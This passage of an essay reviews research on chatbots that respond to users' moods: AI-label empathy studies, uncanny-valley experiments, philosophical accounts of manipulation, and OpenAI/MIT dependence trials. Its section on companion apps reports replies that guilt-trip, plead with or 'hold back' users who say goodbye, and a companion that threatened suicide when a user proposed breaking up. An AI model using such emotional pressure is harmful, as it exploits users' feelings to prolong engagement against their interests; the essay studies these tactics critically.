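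The AI label lowered participants' ratings by 0.70 points for how well the responder had understood them, but by only 0.32 for how accurately the reply captured what they had said. Some people apparently saw that the reply matched what they had said but doubted that the responder understood them.

The course also prints ten of the AI replies. Eight open with some version of "That sounds like a very difficult situation", and seven include a statement about what the person deserves. Those sentences would still fit if moved to another reply. But the replies also include details from the user, such as a truck, a cousin and a lottery machine. They combine these details with general statements like Forer's, as ELIZA did. This doesn't always work. When one person was deciding whether to repair a truck or buy another, the AI replied that both options had pros and cons. That person scored 3.83 for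 feeling heard.

### Later tests of the AI label

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) report nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs. In the first study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote back. They rated the reply as more empathic if they thought it came from a human (d = 0.34).

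Dora Zhao repeated this study for a class at Stanford, using Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4 (*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, 2025). The effect was somewhat larger (d = 0.47) among the 272 people in the final analysis. The write-up gives two different pairs of averages for the main rating, but both favour the human label.

The label seemed to matter less for understanding than for warmth. In Zhao's replication, it made no significant difference to how well understood participants felt (p = 0.078), but it did affect whether they felt cared for and felt that their emotions were shared. Rubin and colleagues also found that the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Knowing that a chatbot is a machine might therefore matter less to users who want it to recognise their mood than to those who want sympathy. But Yin's participants felt less understood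 when they saw an AI label, so the evidence is mixed.

A similar penalty appears in medical advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that participants found advice more empathic when it was labeled as coming from a human rather than an AI (d = 0.27). Advice labeled as coming from both was rated no higher than advice labeled as coming from an AI.

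People also tend to choose human sympathy over AI sympathy. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants given a choice between truthfully labeled human and AI replies chose the human one 57% to 62% of the time across four studies. Yet the AI replies made them feel more heard in each of the three studies that measured this separately. The gap was largest in the second study, at 0.84 points on a seven-point scale, and fell to 0.21 in the third, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders or from people whose replies had earned high ratings.

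These results suggest that a chatbot's words can make people feel read, but that knowing the words came from a chatbot weakens the effect. Most people who say a chatbot read their mood know they are talking to a machine, so they feel read despite the AI label. The label may matter less for jokes, since people rated puns about equally whether they thought a chatbot or a person had sent them. However, none of these experiments measured how well jokes fit a person's mood, and participants judged replies from strangers or an unfamiliar AI rather than a chatbot they had used for months.

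### Swapping the replies

The label experiments don't show how much of the fit comes from tailoring, because everyone in Rubin's studies received a reply to their own experience. To find out, researchers could give some users a reply that the chatbot wrote for somebody else.

In the simplest version, users in different moods make the same request, such as fixing a regex, after a few messages about their day. Some receive the reply written for them. Others receive one written for a user in a different mood. Nobody knows about the swap, and everyone rates how well the reply suited how they felt:

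effect of tailoring = average rating of own replies − average rating of swapped replies

Suppose users rate the replies written for them 5.2 out of 7 on average. If they rate the swapped replies 5.0, tailoring accounts for very little of the fit they perceive. If they rate the swapped replies 3.4, tailoring matters a great deal.

Personal details complicate this. A reply that mentions a flatmate's bet would puzzle anyone who hadn't made one, whatever their mood. The researchers could therefore add a group who receive a reply written for someone else in the same mood. Both groups with swapped replies would then see equally irrelevant details, so a difference between them would have to come from the mood. These invented ratings show what each explanation predicts:

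| Reply received | Users supply the fit | Personal details supply it | Response to mood supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Someone else's, same mood | 5.2 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Someone else's, different mood | 5.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Real results would probably be a mixture. Even a clear effect of the user's mood wouldn't prove that the model had inferred that mood, since it might just be copying a cheerful user's playful typing. The researchers could check this by asking the model to write every reply in a plain style, so that only the choice of joke could vary.

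Long before chatbots, Forer argued that a client's agreement is good evidence for a method only if the method's predictions distinguish one client from another. The psychologist Barry Beyerstein later proposed a test of whether personality readings seem accurate because of the Forer effect. Skepticality's *A Collection of Strange Beliefs, Amusing Deceptions, and Dangerous Delusions* points out that his test still relies on people's judgments. That is less of a problem here, because fit is partly a matter of how the user feels. To find out whether the chatbot had the mood right, researchers would also need users to report their mood before seeing the reply.

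Forer's experiment was only half of such a test. Forer gave everyone the same sketch, with no comparison group that received a genuine analysis, so we can't tell whether a genuine one would have scored higher than 4.26.

Wenger and colleagues came closer in their first two studies, although they weren't testing tailoring. Participants imagined a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died, and wrote three words about how they felt. They then received a reply chosen at random from five that ChatGPT or five research assistants had written in advance. The reply addressed the situation but couldn't take account of the three words. AI replies had their largest advantages over human ones in these two studies, so an AI reply can make people feel heard without any information about their individual reaction.

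In the fourth study, participants received replies to situations from their own lives, and the AI replies scored only 0.26 points higher than the human replies on how heard participants felt. The human replies were now tailored too, and they came from different people, so the result doesn't mean tailoring hurt the AI. A swapped-reply test would avoid this problem by comparing replies from the same chatbot.

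### Can the chatbot still have read the mood?

A user might have felt read by any friendly reply, even if the chatbot did read their mood. Forer didn't use the students' answers, so their praise for the sketch doesn't show whether his questionnaire worked. Similarly, the chatbot that "ignores mood" in the base-rate example might estimate every user's mood correctly and still joke at random.

Yin's experiment adds to the good evidence that language models detect users' emotions. Bing Chat estimated how strongly each participant felt six emotions, and the researchers compared its estimates with the participant's own ratings. For the first person in the published data, it rated sadness 6 out of 7 and fear 5, while the person rated them 7 and 5. Across all six emotions, it was off by an average of 0.83 points. According to USC, the researchers' university, the AI was better at this than untrained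 humans.

Users also notice when a reply doesn't fit. In *Acceptability of a Conversational Agent–Led Digital Program for Anxiety*, a 33-year-old participant complained that many times "it didn't really matter what I said". In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, a participant objected that the chatbot assumed everyone in a conflict was reasonable, when the other team had already shown that they weren't. People can make a vague reply fit, but they don't always do so. If some replies fail because they ignore what the user said, a chatbot that takes it into account could do better.

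## Why can a well-judged reply feel uncanny?

A chatbot's reply can suit someone's mood and still make them uneasy. Morrison was in "complete fear" when EVI guessed correctly about his breakfast, and Emma's first testers found it both amazing and unsettling.

This unease has at least three possible sources. Suppose the person with the regex gets the corrected code, followed by "My stomach dropped when I read that." A chatbot has no stomach, so the user may be disturbed that it seems to have feelings. If the extra line is "I hope your mum took it well", the chatbot seems to know something the user didn't tell it. The user may have forgotten mentioning their mum weeks ago, in a chat the program kept notes on. In a voice chat, the extra line might be an "oh no" that comes half a second late and slightly too bright, which makes the machine seem almost human but not quite.

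All of these lines could be right about the mood. A video persona like Emma could produce them together, so it is hard to tell from a user's account what caused the uncanny feeling.

### Mori's uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese robotics professor Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until a robot looks almost human and suddenly seems creepy. People warm to it again only if the likeness becomes nearly perfect. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley.

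According to *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits* (Stein and MacDorman, 2024), he meant it as advice for designers, not as a scientific theory. Many designers took the advice, which is partly why robots and animated characters tend to have big eyes and stylised faces.

Researchers agree less about whether the uncanny valley exists and what causes it. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) found only mixed support in the few earlier tests. Some researchers blamed abnormal facial features, and others thought humanlike robots remind people of death. Monkeys show the effect too, so at least some of it probably doesn't depend on beliefs about what a robot thinks or feels.

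Mori's idea might also apply to a voice that is slightly too bright or a reply that comes slightly too late, but that needs its own evidence. Nuance Labs compared the timing of Emma's underlying model with that of real people, but didn't measure whether badly timed replies felt eerie.

### Machines that seem to feel

Gray and Wegner proposed that humanlike robots are unnerving because they seem to have minds. They distinguished experience, the capacity to feel and sense, from agency, the capacity to plan and act, and expected people to feel uneasy only when a robot seemed to have experience.

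They first showed 120 people a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its humanlike face, while others saw it from behind, where only its wiring and electrical parts were visible. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw the face rated their unease at 1.77 on average, compared with 1.32 for those who saw the wiring. They also credited the robot with more capacity for pain and fear, but not with more capacity for planning or self-control. Both unease scores are near the bottom of the scale, so even people who saw the face felt little unease on average.

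The next experiment used a written description instead of a face. In it, 45 people read about a supercomputer that was either just very powerful, able to plan and control itself, or able to feel "hunger, fear and other emotions". In a third experiment, 44 people read about a man who was normal, unable to plan, or unable to feel. The table shows the average unease.

| | Ordinary | Changed capacity to plan | Changed capacity to feel |
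|---|---|---|---|
| Computer (gains the capacity) | 1.22 | 1.36 | 3.27 |
| Man (lacks the capacity) | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.88 |

Gray and Wegner conclude that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and are unsettled when either expectation fails. They say a chatbot that conveys emotions might have this effect.

The jump for the computer is large, but hunger and fear are odd feelings to give one. A frightened computer might try to protect itself, and it's unclear what a hungry one would want to eat. A computer that could feel amused might be much less alarming. Participants also read that the computer definitely had feelings, whereas a chatbot user only sees words that suggest them.

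The explanation also fits poorly with a separate survey, in which 28 people rated how well words for feeling and planning described typical humans and computers. The gap between humans and computers was about the same for both kinds of word, so the survey didn't show that people expect machines to lack feelings in particular. Gray and Wegner suggest that people's emotional reactions depend on deeper expectations than the ones they state, which may be true but is harder to test.

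These experiments also don't demonstrate an uncanny valley. That would require showing that unease falls again as a machine's apparent mind becomes more convincing. Gray and Wegner showed only that a machine with feelings was more unnerving than one without.

### The same sympathy from a person or a program

In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) had 92 people watch two characters talk in virtual reality, keeping the characters' behaviour the same and changing only what people believed about it. According to ZME Science, the characters complain about the heat in a virtual plaza, then the woman says she is frustrated by her lack of free time and annoyed at a friend who is late, and the man sympathises.

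All the participants saw the same recording. The researchers told some of them that people controlled the characters and others that a computer did. They also told some that the conversation was scripted and others that the characters were deciding for themselves what to say. Participants found the scene eeriest when they believed the characters were artificial intelligences acting on their own. Those participants didn't find the characters significantly less humanlike or attractive than the others did, so a difference in perceived appearance is unlikely to explain the result.

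Stein and Ohler call this unease the uncanny valley of mind, and suggest that people feel threatened when machines show abilities, such as empathy, that seem to make humans special. Stein and MacDorman add that the impression of emotions may be enough to cause it, even if the machine has no real ones.

I find violated expectations a more convincing explanation than threat. A man who can't feel pain or fear doesn't threaten anyone's belief that humans are special, yet he also unsettled Gray and Wegner's participants. But a machine that empathises might both surprise people and threaten them.

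Stein and Ohler's participants also overheard sympathy meant for somebody else. A user who has just had three rejections may be too grateful for the kindness to find it eerie, or may find it eerier because it is meant for them.

Later experiments repeated the basic finding with other machines. *Mind-Reading Machines* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2022) reports that Appel and others found a robot with feelings eerier than one that could think and plan, and both eerier than one that was just a tool. Taylor and others found a similar pattern with smart speakers. Both studies date from 2020, before ChatGPT, and don't show whether people react the same way to a language model they have chosen to talk to.

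### Machines that seem to read the user

A machine could read people's feelings without seeming to have any of its own. Grundke and colleagues tested this with written descriptions of a robot called Ellix, whose 100 sensors observe things like a person's eyes, voice and posture. In one version Ellix could detect what people think, in another what they feel, and in a third it was only a useful everyday tool.

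In the first experiment, with 335 people, the thought-reading robot scored 4.01 for eeriness on a seven-point scale. The emotion-reading robot scored 3.37 and the tool 3.50, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scores were almost the same in a second experiment, with 536 people and without the tool, at 4.08 for the thought-reading robot and 3.38 for the emotion-reading robot.

Grundke and colleagues suggest that people are used to others noticing their emotions and can control how much they show, but nobody is used to having their thoughts read. If so, "You seem a bit flat today" should be less eerie than "You're wondering whether to give up on this job search."

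That is somewhat reassuring about chatbots that respond to mood. But the tool also watched people's eyes and faces, so it may have been creepy enough to hide any extra unease about reading emotions. The people in the study also only read about a robot that could read emotions, which is easier to be relaxed about than having their own emotions read.

An earlier experiment by Kang and Sundar, described by Grundke and colleagues, found that people judged a robot more negatively when it correctly interpreted sarcasm than when it missed it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Ellix result, because sarcasm involves what someone means as well as how they feel. Similarly, if the user added "lol" after "third rejection today" to hide their disappointment, a chatbot that acknowledges the disappointment reveals what they were trying to hide.

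### Fear on the Replika forum

*Finding love in algorithms* (Li and Zhang, 2024) examines people's conversations with a language model, taken from the same Replika forum that Rocha studied. Li and Zhang collected the forum's public posts from March 2017 to March 2023 and extracted conversations from 35,579 screenshots. Software grouped the conversations by topic, and two research assistants sorted the topics into broader types, such as intimacy, everyday chat and self-disclosure.

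The researchers judged users' emotions from the posts that accompanied the screenshots, not from the conversations. A language model labelled each post as joy, love, surprise, anger, fear or sadness. After extra training on 1,000 posts the assistants had labelled by hand, it labelled about 77% of posts correctly. Joy accounted for 48.2% of posts and fear for 6.7%.

Li and Zhang then compared users and found that those with a larger share of screenshots showing self-disclosure also had a larger share of posts expressing fear. If all of a user's screenshots were of this kind, the predicted share of fearful posts was 3.5 percentage points higher than if none were. The increase was 5.7 points for conversations about mental health and 5.4 for those about immoral behaviour. Everyday chat had no significant link with fear. Jokes and humour made up only 0.7% of the screenshots, but users who shared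 more of them also expressed more joy.

In the posts, the researchers found that fear often arose when Replika seemed to reveal deep thoughts or feelings. In one case it said it hoped to "become a machine beautiful enough that a soul would want to live in it". Li and Zhang changed the wording of messages to protect users' privacy. The finding fits Gray and Wegner's prediction about machines that seem to feel.

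The numbers alone don't establish it, though. The definition of fear included worry, tension and awkwardness, so someone who posted anxiously about their own mental health could count as fearful without finding Replika eerie. There were also so few fearful posts that mislabelling even a modest number of joyful ones as fear would affect the results. Some of the fright was probably for fun, since a popular game on the forum was to give Replika a knife or gun and see what it did.

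Posts by devoted users can't show how common unease is among everyone who tries the app. Someone who found Replika creepy and soon deleted it is unlikely to have joined a forum about it. The study also lacked data on how long or how often people had used Replika. It can't show that a type of conversation caused the fear, because users who were already frightened might be the ones who asked the chatbot about its soul.

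### How much emotion do people want in a reply?

Huang, Xu and Hong (2026), in *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, asked 51 people to choose between an unemotional, a moderately emotional and a deeply emotional reply to each of 12 situations, such as a promotion, a breakup and the death of a loved one. ChatGPT o3 and DeepSeek R1 drafted the replies, and the researchers edited them to keep the length, facts and amount of advice similar. Participants knew that the empathy was computer-generated.

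Deep empathy was most popular for good news and new beginnings: a promotion, a dream job offer and a move to a new apartment. People more often chose the moderate reply for regret over past mistakes. They tended to choose deep or moderate replies after a death, and leaned more towards moderate and unemotional ones after a breakup. The situation had a significant effect overall (p = 0.002), but no two situations differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, so the preferences for individual situations are only suggestive.

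After making their choices, participants rated each style. Moderate and deep replies averaged almost the same, 7.98 and 7.96, well above the 4.96 for unemotional ones. But ratings for deep replies varied much more, with a standard deviation of 2.18 compared with 1.32. People who had all seen the same replies disagreed about the deeply emotional style, which some loved and others didn't.

This finding counts against the idea that emotional language from a machine is generally repellent. It doesn't refute the uncanny valley of mind, because Huang and colleagues measured preference and satisfaction, not eeriness. A reply can also express sympathy without claiming that the machine feels any. For example, "That's a wonderful achievement, and you must be so relieved" is emotional, but the only feelings it describes are the user's.

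### Why the same reply delights one user and disturbs another

Expectations probably explain much of the uncanny feeling. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine may be startled by "I hope your mum took it well", while someone who talks to it every night may be hurt if it doesn't ask. Experiments by Gray and Wegner and by Stein and Ohler support this indirectly. When the researchers changed what people believed about a machine or character, people's unease changed too. But they didn't measure each person's expectations beforehand to test whether the most surprised people were the most disturbed.

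Going by the benign violation theory, a well-judged reply may feel uncanny because it surprises the user and leaves them unsure whether the surprise is harmless. Surprise alone can't explain the feeling, because people enjoy it in jokes. If that uncertainty is the cause, a joke that reminds the user they are talking to a machine might help. EVI made such a joke about skipping coffee to avoid a short circuit, but Morrison was frightened anyway. I don't know of a test of this idea.

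Consent may matter too. Morrison invited EVI to guess about him, whereas someone who asks for a regex hasn't invited a comment on their state of mind. Grundke and colleagues' explanation is consistent with this, since it depends on people feeling in control of what they reveal, but they didn't vary that control. An experiment could have half the participants ask "How do I sound today?" before requesting a regex, and the other half request only the regex. The chatbot would then tell everyone, "You sound a bit flat." If consent matters, the comment should feel eerier to people who hadn't asked.

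Researchers have tested the effect of the stakes slightly more. Huang and colleagues varied the subject and found that preferences changed, but their situations also differed in whether the news was good or bad and whether the user might feel responsible. In the Replika posts, fear was associated with conversations about mental health but not with everyday chat. This fits the idea that people are more easily unsettled when the subject matters, but it is only a correlation. A wrong guess about breakfast is funny, but a guess about whether someone is thinking of giving up may be hard to laugh off even if it is correct.

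Of the six broad personality traits Grundke and colleagues measured in their second experiment, only agreeableness had a significant overall effect. More agreeable people found the mind-reading robots less eerie. People low in conscientiousness found the thought-reading robot much eerier than the emotion-reading one, while highly conscientious people saw little difference. The researchers hadn't predicted this and want to see whether it can be replicated.

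### Does the unease fade with use?

In 2012, Gray and Wegner left open whether people's unease with machines that seem to feel would fade as they got used to them. But they think machines that plan don't bother people partly because people are used to them, which suggests that familiarity could reduce this unease too.

In the study of 51 people, reading a chatbot's emotional replies seemed to make some participants more comfortable with them and put others off. Six participants said beforehand that they preferred an unemotional chatbot. By the end of the session, all six had moved towards more emotion, as had eight others. The number who thought they could form an emotional connection with a chatbot rose from 38 to 44. However, nine of the 19 who had initially preferred deep emotion switched to moderate, often because the deep replies felt exaggerated or artificial. The session lasted only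 about 55 minutes and used prepared replies, so it is weak evidence of how people would react over months of conversation.

The share of users who find a chatbot eerie can fall because uneasy people stop using it, which is easy to mistake for people getting used to it. Suppose that 100 people try a chatbot and 50 find it eerie. If 80% of the uneasy users give up within a month, compared with 20% of the others, 10 uneasy users and 40 comfortable ones remain. The share who find it eerie has fallen from 50% to 20%, although nobody has changed their mind. To test fairly whether people get used to a chatbot, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first conversation and keep asking those who stopped using it.

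Public attitudes aren't very reassuring either. Grundke and colleagues cite a 2019 international study that found attitudes to robots had become more negative over several years, even as robots became more common. But that study compared public opinion over time, and someone can dislike robots in general while growing fond of one they have at home.

The unease might also fade at different rates depending on its source. Developers can fix an "oh no" that comes too late, and users may stop noticing it. The remark about the user's mum may stop seeming mysterious as soon as the user finds the saved note, although they may then wonder what else the chatbot has saved. It is harder to predict how users will react to a chatbot that claims its stomach dropped. They might come to treat the claim as a figure of speech, or find it stranger each time.

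## When does tailoring to a mood become manipulation?

Unease is a poor test for manipulation, because users can enjoy a manipulative reply and feel unsettled by one that isn't manipulative.

In the first case, the chatbot responds to the message about a third rejection by joking that at least the regex had a clear reason for rejecting everything: a missing backslash. In the second case, the code works and the user types, "ok, off to bed". The chatbot replies, "Wow, now you're rejecting me too? That makes four today."

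Both jokes suit the user's style and draw on what the user revealed about their day. The bedtime joke may be funnier, but it comes just as the user tries to leave, and it makes leaving feel slightly unkind.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

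*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what affected their decision.

The backslash joke is covert in a weak sense, because the chatbot doesn't say that it is trying to cheer the user up. Saying so would probably ruin the joke. But the joke doesn't steer a decision or exploit a weakness. The bedtime joke is meant to persuade the user to stay. The user can see that, but they may not consider that the app earns more from long sessions, or that the joke works by playing on whatever upset them that day.

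Guilt trips don't fit this account easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, points out that people usually notice guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, yet still call them manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that when a guilt trip is obvious, the person behind it has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. On that view, a user who sees through the bedtime joke has faced a failed attempt at manipulation.

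Noggle's account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the most influential, handles guilt trips more easily. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from what the manipulator regards as its ideal setting. In one of his examples, a man sulks about where to eat when it is his friend's turn to choose. She already knows what he wants, so he hides nothing from her, but he is trying to make her give his wishes more weight than she should.

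The bedtime joke works like the sulk. Going to bed wrongs nobody, so guilt doesn't suit the situation. The backslash joke could be what Noggle calls "non-rational counselling", which moves a lever towards its ideal setting without offering an argument. His example is a vivid description of starving children, meant to make the listener give their suffering its proper weight. Someone who jokes about a backslash may similarly think the user would be better off dwelling less on the rejections for a minute.

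But someone who believed the companies had good reasons, and used the backslash joke to hint that they didn't, would be manipulating the user a little, even if they meant it kindly.

A third account requires neither hiding nor faulty mental states. The Stanford encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Moti Gorin, who describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Michael Klenk, another philosopher, argues that indifference to reasons is enough for manipulation. On his view, a manipulator chooses a method because it works and doesn't care whether it shows the other person a reason to do what the manipulator wants.

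Suppose a company tests thousands of replies to "off to bed" and keeps the ones that hold users longest. Some of those replies might contain a good reason to stay, such as a second bug in the regex, but only by luck. This account describes automated systems better than the other two do, because a company can end up using a guilt trip that nobody planned.

But a lot of harmless influence doesn't provide reasons either. Dressing up for a date or an interview gives poor evidence of what someone is like on other days, yet few would call it manipulation. Jokes rarely give anyone a reason for anything. The encyclopedia also raises the question of which reasons count. The user who wants to sleep has a reason of sorts to stop chatting, but also one to continue, since they might enjoy another half-hour.

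### What companion apps say to users who leave

The bedtime joke is invented, but companion apps do send similar replies. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps, including Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation. GPT-4o played the user, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a farewell from a fixed list, such as "It's time for me to head out." They collected 200 replies from each app and judged which were emotionally manipulative.

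| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31.2%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, tempted the user with something such as a selfie, ignored the goodbye or described holding the user back by force.

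The researchers call these "real farewells" in the abstract, but no real user was trying to leave. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they picked popular characters at random, and Character.ai's characters are created by users. A character that a user wrote as a jealous boyfriend will probably object to goodbyes. The percentages therefore show what a visitor might encounter on each app, but not how much of it the company designed.

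They also don't measure how often users encounter these replies, because many people leave without saying goodbye. In conversations from Flourish and two chatbots outside the test, the researchers found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of chats. If 37.4% of those farewells drew a manipulative reply, roughly 4% to 9% of all chats would contain one, though the two sets of figures come from different apps. Farewells were more common in longer chats, so the most engaged users would probably see more of these replies.

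De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie gave each person one of six replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average messages sent afterwards | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Says goodbye and wishes them a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
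| Says it exists only for them and needs them | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Grabs their arm and says they're not going | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Says it wants to tell them one more thing | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the replies caused people to stay. De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of up to 14 times, though the average message counts imply nearly 16. Both figures sound large because the starting point was so low. The most effective reply gained about three messages and 82 seconds.

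Part of that gain may come from leaving the conversation open rather than from manipulation. The ordinary goodbye ended the conversation, while anyone who wanted to hear the "one more thing" had to write back. A useful comparison would be a reply that gives an honest reason to stay, such as "Before you go, I've spotted a second bug." If people stayed just as long after that reply, the unfinished conversation would explain the effect better than manipulation would.

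Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while the other tactics led people to send more messages partly by making them angry. Participants didn't stay because they expected to enjoy the chat. Clingy replies can also keep people talking because people are polite to chatbots. The researchers read 250 chats in which people had kept writing. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely. One participant told the clingy companion, "You take care of yourself too".

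The most effective tactic, "one more thing", was also among the least resented. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average was 43 for "one more thing", 46 for a neutral farewell and 74 for grabbing the user's arm. But people rated "one more thing" as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. They could recognise the tactic when a researcher asked about it, so it may not count as hidden under Susser and colleagues' strict definition, even though it worked on people in the middle of a chat.

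None of the tested replies was a joke. Humour might make a guilt trip harder to recognise, or it might give the user an easy way to laugh and leave.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat logs. The companions closely matched the user's perspective and presented themselves as always available. They also coaxed users to keep talking, asked to be cared for and sometimes begged for love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up.

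The researchers recruited participants through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is. But it does show that the same companion can be attuned to a user and also pressure them. Someone who has felt understood by a companion for months may find its plea much harder to ignore than Jessie's participants did after 15 minutes.

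### Whose intention would count?

Noggle and Susser et al. both require a manipulator to have an intention, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot has any. A company does have aims, and those could lead to the bedtime joke in several ways.

In the simplest case, the company writes "discourage users from leaving" into the chatbot's standing instructions. The company then intends the influence, and the chatbot carries it out much as a salesperson follows a script. It makes little difference whether the chatbot itself intends anything.

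A company could instead train the chatbot to maximise session length, and the chatbot could learn to make users feel guilty because it keeps them talking, even if the company never thought about guilt. On Noggle's account, the company might not be manipulating users, because it didn't try to produce an emotion it considered inappropriate. On Klenk's account it would be, because it selected whatever worked and ignored why. Klenk's account seems better here, because otherwise a company could avoid the charge of manipulation by not looking at what its training had produced.

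A chatbot might also pick up clingy goodbyes from romantic fiction in its training data, without anyone intending to make sessions longer. It is hard to call that manipulation on any of the three accounts. But if the company later notices the goodbyes and keeps them because they keep users chatting, it now intends to make sessions longer.

The farewell study can't distinguish these cases. De Freitas and colleagues point out that the five apps with manipulative replies all sold premium features, while Flourish didn't. That fits a profit motive, but Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five even though it, like PolyBuzz and Talkie, also carried advertising, which rewards long sessions. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of the business model from that of other differences among them. Chen and Hiniker also blame the profit motive, but their interviews with users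 can't show what a company intended.

Noggle defines manipulation by intention and accepts an uncomfortable consequence: someone who sincerely believes that an influence is good for the other person isn't manipulating them, even if the belief is foolish. By this definition, a company that believed its users were better off chatting than sleeping wouldn't be manipulating them, though people could still criticise it for carelessness or greed. Noggle also thinks intentions are usually too hard to establish for blame to work well. A company's intentions may be easier to establish than a friend's, because companies keep records such as training targets, test results and emails.

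Regulators can sometimes act without settling when tailoring becomes manipulation. Chen and Hiniker describe how the dating company Match Group used "someone likes you" notifications to draw people back or sell subscriptions. The US Federal Trade Commission obtained an order that restricts the company's deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and easier cancellation.

Whether an influence is manipulative is also a separate question from how much harm it does. *Autonomy and online manipulation* criticises Susser and colleagues for defining manipulation as a loss of autonomy, and argues that researchers have to test whether manipulation leads to that loss. They also have to test whether it leads to emotional reliance.

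### Does an engaging chatbot make people dependent?

The largest body of evidence comes from two linked studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) studied existing ChatGPT users. Software searched over 3 million conversations for signs such as affection or requests for support, and 4,076 users answered a survey.

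Most of the about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode showed a given sign rarely or never, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. Users who called ChatGPT a friend tended to show more of these signs. These are correlations, and Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether a rise in emotional use came from the chatbot or from events in the user's life.

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

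Of the versions in the trial, the engaging voice is the closest to a chatbot designed for attunement, because its instructions made it more responsive and expressive. People used it for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, the voices probably caused the longer use compared with text, although the high dropout rate makes this somewhat less certain.

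After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who used text. The largest difference was in emotional dependence with the engaging voice (a coefficient of −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5).

That adjustment makes the result harder to interpret, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. Six minutes a day is typical with the engaging voice, but someone who types for that long may be unusually keen. At equal usage, the two groups therefore contain somewhat different kinds of people, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

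At equal usage, people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and showed more dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers allowed for earlier scores. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so it may not have caused these problems. A bad month, for example, could lead someone both to chat more and to see friends less.

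Overall, participants became a little less lonely and socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both changes.

The trial therefore found no sign that an expressive voice makes the average user dependent. Heavy users of the neutral voice did worse on some measures than heavy users of text, so a colder chatbot isn't necessarily safer. But harm to a few people may not show up in an average, and the most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with freely chosen topics. The trial also didn't test chatbots that plead with users to stay, so it can't show what happens when a chatbot combines warmth with pressure.

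### What OpenAI's emotional-reliance scores mean

OpenAI tested GPT-Live for emotional reliance before releasing it. On prompts taken from real conversations, the larger model, GPT-Live-1, scored 0.82, below Advanced Voice Mode's 0.88. On synthetic prompts, it scored 0.91, an improvement on Advanced Voice Mode's 0.72.

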